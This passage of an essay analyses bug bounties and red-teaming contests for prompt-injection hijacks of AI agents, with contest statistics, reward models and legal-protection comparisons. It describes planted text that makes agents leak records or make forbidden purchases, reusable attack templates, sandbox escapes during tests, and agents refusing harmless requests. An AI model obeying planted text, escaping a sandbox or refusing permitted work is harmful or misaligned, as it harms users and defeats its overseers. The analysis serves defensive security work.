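The bonuses reward high-quality reports and loyalty, with five tiers for returning hunters. Short campaigns will pay extra for testing newly launched features. OpenAI also topped up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new ranges. Google's 2024 experiment suggests that this is a sensible use of money, because higher rewards there brought in many more reports of exceptional quality.

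People who hijack agents are less certain to benefit. The November changes concern the security bounty, and the safety bounty may pay no more than it did in March. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one program to the other, so a hijack that exposes a mistake in permissions might earn the higher rates, but one that works only because the model obeys planted text probably won't.

Other companies set different limits. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its AI reward program, sending reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Anthropic's bounty excludes "model content and responses", so it is unclear whether some hijacks qualify. Meta has excluded some AI flaws because nobody can reproduce them consistently, which is stricter than OpenAI's 50% threshold. The reward tables of Google's main program and of Microsoft's subsidiary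 GitHub cover flaws of every kind, so they don't show what a hijack would earn.

### Why the usual reward tables fit badly

Reward tables are designed for flaws that are either present or absent, but a hijack works with some probability. OpenAI's 50% rule deals with this by rewarding only attacks that work at least half the time. An engineer can confirm such an attack in a few minutes, and a hunter can't get paid for a single lucky success. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time earns no reward, even though it will hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

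The threshold is also hard to apply reliably with few runs. Suppose a hunter runs an attack 20 times and reports it if at least 10 runs succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass this test about one time in four, and an attack with a true rate of 60% will fail it about one time in eight. With 100 runs, each error happens less than 3% of the time. A program that sets a threshold should therefore say how many runs it expects and which version of the product counts, because the company may have updated the agent between the hunter's test and its own.

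Contest results don't show how many attacks would pass. The 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed counts every attempt, including ideas that never worked. It measures how hard it is to find an attack, but an attack may succeed most of the time once a contestant has found it.

**Many reports can have one cause.** A company can recognize duplicates fairly easily when one line of code is at fault, but this is much harder with hijacks. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks by one contestant that were small variations on a single template. Paying for each report would have meant paying 63 times for one idea, while paying only once would have given nothing for the useful discovery that the idea works in 21 scenarios. A company could reasonably treat two reports as the same flaw if the fix for one also stops the other, but it can't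 apply this rule until it has a fix.

A fix may only partly work. Say a company retrains its model on a reported attack and the success rate falls from 60% to 5%, but another hunter rewords the text and raises it back to 55%. If the company calls this a duplicate, hunters have no reason to test its fixes. If it pays in full, hunters could hold back rewordings of their own attacks and sell them one at a time. The company could discourage this by paying more at the start to hunters who submit all their variations, and paying a smaller reward to anyone who later gets around the fix.

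OpenAI once avoided these problems by excluding model safety from its bounty. In 2023 it sent model safety reports to a separate form because investigating them took so much specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The new program keeps some of that reasoning, since OpenAI considers paying for harms outside its listed categories only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which many hijacks don't have.

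### One hijack, two prices

The severity of a hijack depends mostly on what the agent can access and do. In this invented example, two products run on the same model. One sorts newsletters and can only move or label messages. The other is an office assistant that can read shared files and email anyone. The same planted email hijacks each product in 40 of 100 runs, and an attacker sends it to 1,000 users of each.

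| | Newsletter sorter | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the hijacked agent does | Hides a message | Sends a contract to a stranger |
| Average harm per success | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected successes | 400 | 400 |
| Expected total harm | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Reward at 1% of the harm | $80 | $8,000 |

The attack text and its success rate are the same, but one report is worth a hundred times as much as the other. (In practice the company would need a minimum above $80, or nobody would bother to write the report.)

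Neither report would meet a 50% threshold. If the attack on the newsletter sorter worked 60% of the time, it would meet the threshold, although the expected harm would be only $12,000. The attack on the office assistant would still not meet it, despite an expected harm of $800,000. A company that wants a threshold would do better to lower it as the possible harm rises.

Limiting an agent's access also lowers the calculated harm and reward. If the office assistant asks before it emails a stranger, and one user in twenty approves without reading, the expected number of leaks falls from 400 to 20, the harm to $40,000 and the reward to $400. The model is still as easy to fool, and other products built on it may have no approval step, so its maker may still want to pay for the report.

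These sums are only as accurate as the guesses behind them. A bounty hunter doesn't know how many people use a product or what they have connected to it, and an average hides the rare leak that ruins someone. Companies could instead publish a few broad reward bands, based on what the agent can do and how often the attack works. The bands would be crude, but a hunter could estimate her reward before spending a month on the work.

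### The 2025 contest

The largest public contest with published results ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan organized it with the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes. Contestants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, a medical clerk agent had access to the records of 100 patients, and the contestant had to obtain another patient's records. In another, the contestant had to get an agent to sell 1,250 vials of insulin at $350 or more each, although the legal maximum was $35. In a third, contestants tried to get a shopping agent to buy a gun when it had information that its user was 14.

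In the clerk and insulin scenarios, the contestant typed to the agent directly, so these attacks didn't hijack another person's agent. Other scenarios used planted text, which worked far more often. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, planted text got agents to take prohibited actions in 36.8% of sessions, compared with 4.2% for direct attacks. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%.

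The prize money came to $171,800, which Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides as follows:

- $86,000 went to the people who broke the most scenarios.
- $45,000 was for sharing among all successful attacks, up to a limit. If 3,000 attacks shared $15,000, each would earn $5.
- $25,800 was for the first person to break every scenario in a weekly round on a given model, at $300 a time.
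- $10,000 rewarded people who found harmless requests that agents refused.
- $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed.

The prizes for needless refusals were a good idea, because a developer can make an agent hard to hijack by having it refuse nearly everything. Contestants scored only once for each scenario on each model, which encouraged them to move on to new targets but gave them no reason to make an attack more reliable.

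Automated judges assessed each attack immediately, and experts from the UK institute heard appeals. The organizers hid the models' names and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify the models. Contestants could register only once, had to write every attack by hand, and had to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones. Models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, with a space for the attacker's request, produced violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

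Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models violated their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Those models are old now. Claude Fable 5.1 had much lower violation rates against later contest attacks, which suggests that developers have learned a good deal since.

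### The follow-up and the $300,000 contest

Gray Swan's next contest with published results offered $40,000 over three weeks and limited attacks to planted text. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded most often, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer control and 2.5% for coding. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

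In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. This contest also concerns planted text. New scenarios came out weekly until November 2, and there seem to be no published results as of early December.

Contestants work in sandboxes, simulated environments closed off from real systems. Gray Swan's staff and outside testers try to break out of the sandboxes before the contest, and the company monitors the agents during it. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown flaw and escaped.

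The rules require a human participant to operate each AI agent. Gray Swan bars participants from this contest and later ones if they ignore a misbehaving agent. This is an obvious precaution after a year in which agents from four AI companies got into real systems during tests. The threat of a ban also gives contestants a personal reason to keep watching their agents.

### How contests compare with bounties

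A bounty hunter attacks the product that customers use, with its real filters and permissions, whereas a contestant attacks a simplified copy. A contest with simulated tools would probably have missed the Amazon Bedrock flaw, which came from the platform's default permissions. Gray Swan tries to make its scenarios lifelike, for example by building coding tasks from real software projects and transcripts, but contestants don't have to work out how to get their text in front of an agent.

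A contest may also test models with different settings from those customers use. Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most models, to be fair to those that don't have it. They tested one model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, both ways, and replayed attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Attacks may therefore succeed somewhat less often against customers who leave reasoning on than they did in the contest.

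Contests protect bystanders much better than bounties do. The tester who wants to plant a comment on a public forum (case 3) can use a simulated forum, and the tester who wants her agent to place an order (case 4) can use a simulated shop, which has no owner to object. Under a bounty, other people's safety depends on every hunter following the rules. A sandbox can also fail, as when a setup error connected Irregular's exercises to the internet, but then one organizer can stop the whole test.

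Contests can also attract people who don't think of themselves as security researchers. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's online community has grown to about 15,000 people, though far fewer have competed in any one contest.

Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, contestants mostly had to trick a chatbot into saying something. Now they have to understand an agent's tools and set up an attack around them, which takes more technical skill. He said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep it engaged. Still, he thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new platform has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing.

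His explanation is plausible, but Gray Swan sells testing and recruits testers through these contests, so it has an interest in describing skilled people as scarce. Participation fell from almost 2,000 people in the 2025 contest to 464 in the follow-up, but the prize money fell in proportion, to about $86 per participant in both contests. If that ratio held for $300,000, about 3,500 people would take part. Two contests are too few to establish a pattern, but the turnout in October will help test whether skill or money limits participation.

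Contest data is more informative than a list of bounty reports because it includes failed attempts. A company that receives six hijack reports doesn't know whether six people tried or six thousand. Contest organizers record every attempt, so researchers can calculate success rates and compare models on the same scenarios. Sponsors can also enter unreleased models, which public bounties on released products don't cover.

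Contest data has its own weaknesses. Contestants choose which models and scenarios to attack, so some get more skilled attention than others. In 2025 the organizers added OpenAI's o3 late, when contestants already had weeks of practice, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of attacks, so if one person reused a template dozens of times with small changes, each use still counts.

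Access to the data is limited as well. In the follow-up, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while the UK and US government institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that hadn't worked on any closed model. Keeping the rest private denies criminals a ready-made collection of attacks, but other researchers can't easily check the results or use the attacks to build defenses.

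Microsoft took a more open approach with LLMail-Inject, a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants attacked an email assistant protected by specific defenses. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes improving such defenses as a main purpose of the contest. The data set is public (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Releasing such data is easier to justify for a research system than for a product that millions of people have connected to their email.

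### Complaints about scope, pay and sponsors

Bounty terms exclude a lot of what researchers study. A tester who shows that an agent treats customers differently by race, or who finds a hijack that works 30% of the time, may get nothing from OpenAI's program. Companies can fairly reply that a bounty is an offer to buy certain information, and that they need reports their engineers can act on. I find this a convincing reason to exclude reports of rude language, but a much less convincing one for the 30% hijack, because an engineer can measure whether a fix lowers the hijack's success rate.

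Low **pay** is another complaint. The prizes offered in the 2025 contest worked out to less than $3 per successful attack, and those in the follow-up to less than $5. But many of the successful attacks were nearly identical, and some contestants entered to learn or to get a job. Gray Swan and the UK institute promised the top ten contestants in 2025 faster job interviews.

The $7,500 ceiling for agent products is harder to defend. Planted text usually takes less technical work to write than a browser exploit, so a lower typical reward makes sense. But an agent with access to someone's email and files is about as sensitive as a product can be, and higher rewards had the most effect for Google's most sensitive products. A company could keep ordinary hijack rewards modest and pay several times more for a reliable hijack that reaches private data without the user's approval.

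Critics may also distrust contests in which AI companies pay for the prizes and help choose the tests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the partners who helped design the follow-up, and employees of all three co-wrote the study. In the October contest, the public can test only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan tests some models without safeguards in private contests, where participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

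This concern has good answers. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for contestants to favor or target a sponsor, and government experts helped with the judging in 2025. The published results were also unflattering to the sponsors, since contestants broke every sponsor's models. But a sponsor can still allow attacks on its model in a simulated inbox while leaving out a product whose permissions it knows were set carelessly. It would help to publish who proposed each scenario and to let the government institutes choose some of them.

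Contests run by security vendors deserve more suspicion. In November 2026, Cato Networks offered $10,000 to anyone who could hack its tool for protecting AI agents (Cawley, 2026, *This security company is offering $10,000 to anyone*). If nobody wins, the vendor can advertise that, but the best attackers may have had better-paid work. The result would mean more if the vendor published how many people tried, how long they spent and what the rules prohibited.

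Some vendor contests are closer to training. CrowdStrike, another security company, ran a $100,000 game about attacks on agents from August 31 to September 29, 2026. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* says the game was meant to make these threats tangible and help security staff prepare for them. It also says an earlier game drew thousands of players. The game also promotes a CrowdStrike product. But if Fredrikson is right that skilled testers are becoming scarcer, a game that teaches thousands of people the basics may help even without finding new flaws.

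## Setting protection and payment together

A tester who has found a hijack weighs the reward and the legal risk together, so a company that changes only one can push her toward a choice it didn't want, such as testing the hijack on strangers.

### A tester's three choices

Suppose a tester has written hidden text that seems to hijack a popular office assistant, but she hasn't proved it yet. She can stay silent. She can prove the hijack on her own accounts with dummy files and report it privately. Or she can prove it live, by planting the text where strangers' agents will read it, and then report what happened. If she reports, her expected payoff is:

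**(chance of acceptance × reward) + reputation − effort − (chance of legal action × its cost)**

Silence costs nothing and pays nothing. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Private report | Live proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 80% |
| Reward | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Value of reputation | $500 | $1,000 |
| Remaining effort | $1,500 | $500 |
| Chance of legal action | 3% | 10% |
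| Cost of legal action | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected payoff** | **−$500** | **−$1,300** |

Companies are more likely to accept live proof because they can't easily call it theoretical. It also attracts more attention and takes less work, since the tester doesn't have to build a private copy of anything, but it carries more legal risk. With these numbers she stays silent, and the company never learns of the flaw.

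The next table changes the rules and leaves everything else as it was.

| Rule | Private report | Live proof | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward doubled to $8,000 | $1,500 | $1,900 | Live proof |
| Payment for damage shown: $1,000 if contained, $10,000 if live | −$2,000 | $3,500 | Live proof |
| Immunity for everyone | $1,000 | $3,700 | Live proof |
| Immunity for contained demonstrations only | $1,000 | −$1,300 | Private report |
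| The same, plus $8,000 for potential harm, however shown | $3,000 | $1,900 | Private report |
| The same, but live proof earns nothing | $3,000 | −$4,500 | Private report |

Raising the reward alone helps only within a narrow range. The tester reports privately when the reward is between $5,000 and about $6,700, but above that, live proof becomes more attractive because it is more likely to be accepted. Paying for damage shown is worse, because a contained demonstration is designed to avoid damage. Unconditional immunity removes the one large deterrent to experimenting on strangers.

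The last two rules work because the tester gains nothing by finding victims. The company pays her for what an attacker could do with the flaw and protects her only if she kept her test contained.

### Assumptions that would reverse the result

Whether the tester reports privately depends heavily on companies treating her report fairly. Under the rule that pays $8,000 however she shows the harm, live proof becomes her better choice if companies accept fewer than about 36% of contained reports. If live proof earns nothing, she still does better by reporting privately until acceptance falls to one in eight, at which point staying silent is equally good for her.

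If companies and prosecutors take legal action against fewer than about 8% of live tests, instead of 10%, live proof is again the better choice for testers under the rule that pays for it. This is a good reason to withhold payment as well as protection, because a company controls its own payments but not how often prosecutors bring charges.

Even under the strictest rule, a tester would choose a live stunt if she expected the publicity to be worth more than $8,500 to her career. The model also leaves out the possibility that she sells the attack. It treats a 3% chance of losing $50,000 as a $1,500 cost, but someone with no savings would probably give the risk more weight than that and stay silent.

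Finally, the company has to assess potential harm honestly. If its reviewers value every hijack that harmed no one at less than $2,000, the tester has no financial reason to report one, even with full legal protection.

### Two programs that already protect people conditionally

Two US programs have offered conditional protection for decades. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of dangerous incidents, mostly from pilots. The audit policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Neither pays for reports, so neither shows how conditional protection works when combined with a bounty.

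The terms below come from FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, and EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000).

| | Aviation | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | NASA, the space agency, which can't punish pilots | EPA, which also enforces the law |
| **Deadline** | 10 days after the violation, or after the person should have known of it | 21 days after discovery, with a fix normally within 60 days |
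| **Benefit** | No fine or license suspension, though the FAA may still record a violation | EPA waives the punitive part of the fine, or 75% of it if the company had no systematic way of finding violations |
| **Exclusions** | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, and people with a violation in the past five years | Serious harm, imminent danger, repeat violations, breaches of earlier settlements, and problems that the law already required the company to monitor |

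EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, but guilty individuals remain liable. To qualify, a company must also discover the violation before the government or an outside complainant does, take steps to prevent another, and cooperate. EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, so that competitors that complied aren't at a disadvantage.

#### Pilots and the neutral recipient

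The aviation system began after a plane hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised to waive penalties, but aviation groups didn't trust the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing. Reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the names attached.

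At first, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes the dispute that followed. FAA head Langhorne Bond complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and said that immunity had blocked another 116. A congressman replied that over a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA within its 45-day limit.

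A compromise in 1979 restricted the waiver to the person who filed the report and excluded people with earlier violations. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the system, thinks the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the program. Reynard also considers a rule against using a report as evidence against its author "essential", but thinks a waiver of penalties may not be.

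The evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly good. An earlier FAA program for near misses collapsed after the agency revoked immunity, according to hearing witnesses whom Eisenbraun cites, and reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over. Those witnesses wanted to keep the waiver, and NASA's arrival changed several things at once. But reporting also kept growing after immunity was narrowed in 1979, so the change didn't deter most people. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 paper, describes an increase from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

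Safety benefits are harder to count. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, but acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents were prevented. In one case, reports led to changes in air traffic procedures at Las Vegas after controllers had twice directed pilots toward high ground at an unsafe altitude. Amnesty doesn't guarantee success. *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found limited progress in a separate FAA program that promised airlines amnesty for disclosing violations.

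A pilot is protected only if the violation was accidental. That condition wouldn't work for testers, because they hijack agents on purpose. A program for testers would have to base protection on whether the tester contained the experiment. It could then protect her if something escaped by accident and she reported it promptly.

#### Companies that report themselves

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the audit policy between 1995 and 2020 (EPA, 2021). The agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved an employee's death and another the evacuation of the surrounding area.

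The low number of refusals might mean that the exclusion causes companies little trouble, or that companies with serious violations didn't come forward. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give reason to suspect the latter. They compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy in 1994–1999 with those EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those EPA found. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries. The fines proposed before any reduction also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious.

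AI companies that offer legal protection but little money may receive many trivial reports and few serious ones. Basing payment on the harm a flaw could cause should help, since testers would earn the most for reporting dangerous flaws. But any condition that excludes "serious harm" must refer only to harm the tester caused. If it also covered harm the flaw could cause, it would exclude the reports companies need most.

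*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found fewer accidental toxic releases, but only at facilities with clean records. But in a sample of 178 chemical plants, emissions followed similar trends whether or not a plant had used the policy.

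The EPA opposes laws that would give companies immunity for violations they report, because regulators couldn't then punish people who put others in danger. That objection applies fully to a tester who planted text on a public forum (case 3), but it is much weaker for one who used only her own accounts.

### Making the private report easier

**Test environments.** A company could give testers accounts on its real product, already filled with marker data and connected to a fake shop or bank. If this cut the effort of a contained test from $1,500 to $500, the private report in the first table would gain $500 instead of losing $500, for the same reward. The turnout at hijacking contests shows that people will use such environments. But a simplified copy can miss flaws in the real product's permissions, and a badly configured one can connect to the real internet.

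**Companies should pay for partial findings.** A tester may have a hijack that works 30% of the time, or one step of a longer attack. If a company pays only for the finished attack, she has a reason to keep testing, perhaps from a second account after a ban (case 5). A modest payment for the part she has proved lets her stop. EPA's 75% reduction is similar, since a company that found its violation by chance but meets every other condition still gets most of the benefit. Partial payments would attract more weak reports, so the company should require a file or script that reproduces each finding.

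**Legal defense funds.** A fund that pays for lawyers reduces the cost of legal action. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which Google helped start in 2023, does this for good-faith researchers. If a fund covered 80% of the costs in the first table, the private report would be worth $700. But if it also covered live tests, live proof would be worth $2,700, so a fund should normally support only people who contained their tests. It might make an exception when the dispute is about whether the test was contained, because the tester may need a lawyer to show that it was.

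### Keeping out bad reports

A deposit that is refunded only if the report proves real makes careless reporting expensive. Without one, a hunter can earn $2,500 by sending in 100 unchecked suspicions, five of them real. If each report required a $50 deposit, the hunter would lose $4,750 on the 95 false ones. Any deposit above about $26 would make the list unprofitable.

No published study seems to have measured how deposits affect reports of agent hijacking. Deposits could do real damage, because a company may fail to reproduce a genuine hijack that works only some of the time, and $50 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a consultant. The company shouldn't profit from rejecting reports. It could give forfeited deposits to a charity and refund anyone who supplies complete logs, even if the report is a duplicate.

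**Reputation thresholds** don't require money up front. GitHub's quality score for newcomers is one example. Toffel and Short's finding about clean records somewhat supports trusting people with a good history, though companies that pollute are a distant comparison. But a threshold could exclude an unknown person with an exceptional attack. Aviation handles this well by letting anyone file a report and counting a poor record only against the waiver of penalties. A bounty program could likewise accept reports from anyone and reserve faster review and higher rewards for people with good records.

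### A neutral body

Most of these choices work better if the company isn't the only judge. An outside panel could decide whether a tester contained her demonstration, whether a report was a duplicate and how much harm the flaw could do. In the first table, raising the chance of acceptance from 50% to 70% would make the private report worth $300 instead of −$500.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the firms that audit AI companies. It recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. It also recommends safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, if auditors follow established best practices. Independent testers don't have an auditor's access to company secrets, but they would also benefit from a judge the company can't dismiss.

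The same body could pay for flaws that several vendors share. If one attack template works on nine companies' models, each company may prefer to let the others pay. If the template is worth $9,000 to the nine together, a common fund could charge each $1,000 and pay the tester once, so she wouldn't have to argue with nine reviewers. Getting companies to join would be the hard part, because those that stay out would still learn about the flaw.

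A neutral body also needs enough staff. InvestigateWest, a news organization, reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every aviation report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them. Linda Connell, then the system's director, said its funding had been flat since 1997. A body that receives thousands of AI-written reports could fall behind much faster.

### Testers who don't know the rules

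Conditions can influence a tester only if she knows them, believes them and weighs them before acting. Critics can reasonably doubt all of this.

Many people won't know the rules. Even in aviation, an official evaluation in 1979 found too little awareness of the system outside professional pilots and controllers. A company can reduce the problem by putting a one-page summary where testers will see it, such as in the notice it sends when it flags an account. It can also forgive minor first mistakes that hurt nobody.

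Getting testers to trust a promise of legal protection is harder than making one. Pilots didn't trust the FAA's promise not to penalize those who reported safety problems until NASA collected the reports, so AI companies may also need an outside organization to receive testers' reports.

Some testers, perhaps an excited 19-year-old who has just hijacked an agent, won't weigh the risks at all. The best response is to make contained testing the easiest option, because a ready-made test account can attract people who never think about lawsuits. Some people will still test unsafely, but unconditional immunity wouldn't teach them to be careful either, and strangers would suffer the harm.

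### Conditions that silence critics

Combining protection and payment could give companies more power over their critics. The company writes the conditions and decides whether a tester has met them, so it can both withhold the money and threaten to sue. This could discourage testers from publishing results that embarrass the company.

This worry is justified where a company alone judges good faith or controls publication indefinitely. Legal protection should depend on facts about the tester's conduct that an outsider can check, such as whose accounts she used and when she reported. She should keep it even if the company rejects her report or she publishes after an agreed period. The company can still withhold the reward if she publishes sooner.

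NASA publishes aviation reports without names, and Eisenbraun notes that some people considered the responsible government agency's inability to withhold or manipulate the information a major strength of the program. EPA publishes its settlements under the audit policy. An AI company could likewise publish a list of rejected reports with the reasons, leaving out the attack text, so that others could see whether it was rejecting criticism or just bad work.

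### When a bounty becomes a ransom

A company that bases bounties on the harm a flaw could cause shows people how valuable a dangerous flaw is. Someone who finds one may threaten to release it unless the company pays more than the published reward, and a frightened company may pay and call the payment a bounty.

Something like this happened at Uber in November 2016, when two hackers told the company they had obtained its data, including personal details of about 57 million riders and drivers, and demanded a six-figure payment. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty program, which normally paid up to $10,000, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they hadn't taken or stored any data. Uber didn't tell the public about the breach until a year later.

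The hackers pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to extort money. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the agreements had authorized the intrusion after the fact.

The Uber case is good evidence that a company can use a bounty program to disguise a ransom, but weak evidence that ordinary bounties create extortionists. The hackers had leverage because they held real people's data. Uber paid them ten times its usual maximum, which in the model's terms was payment for damage shown. A tester who has only dummy files can still threaten to publish an attack, but not to release stolen records.

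A company can limit the remaining danger by publishing its rewards in advance and requiring full details before it discusses payment. A tester who thinks the reward is too low should be able to appeal to an outside panel, so that a complaint about money needn't turn into a threat. If a tester does make a threat, the company should involve the police and handle the matter outside its bounty program. It should also tell affected users whenever real data has leaked, whether or not it has paid anyone.
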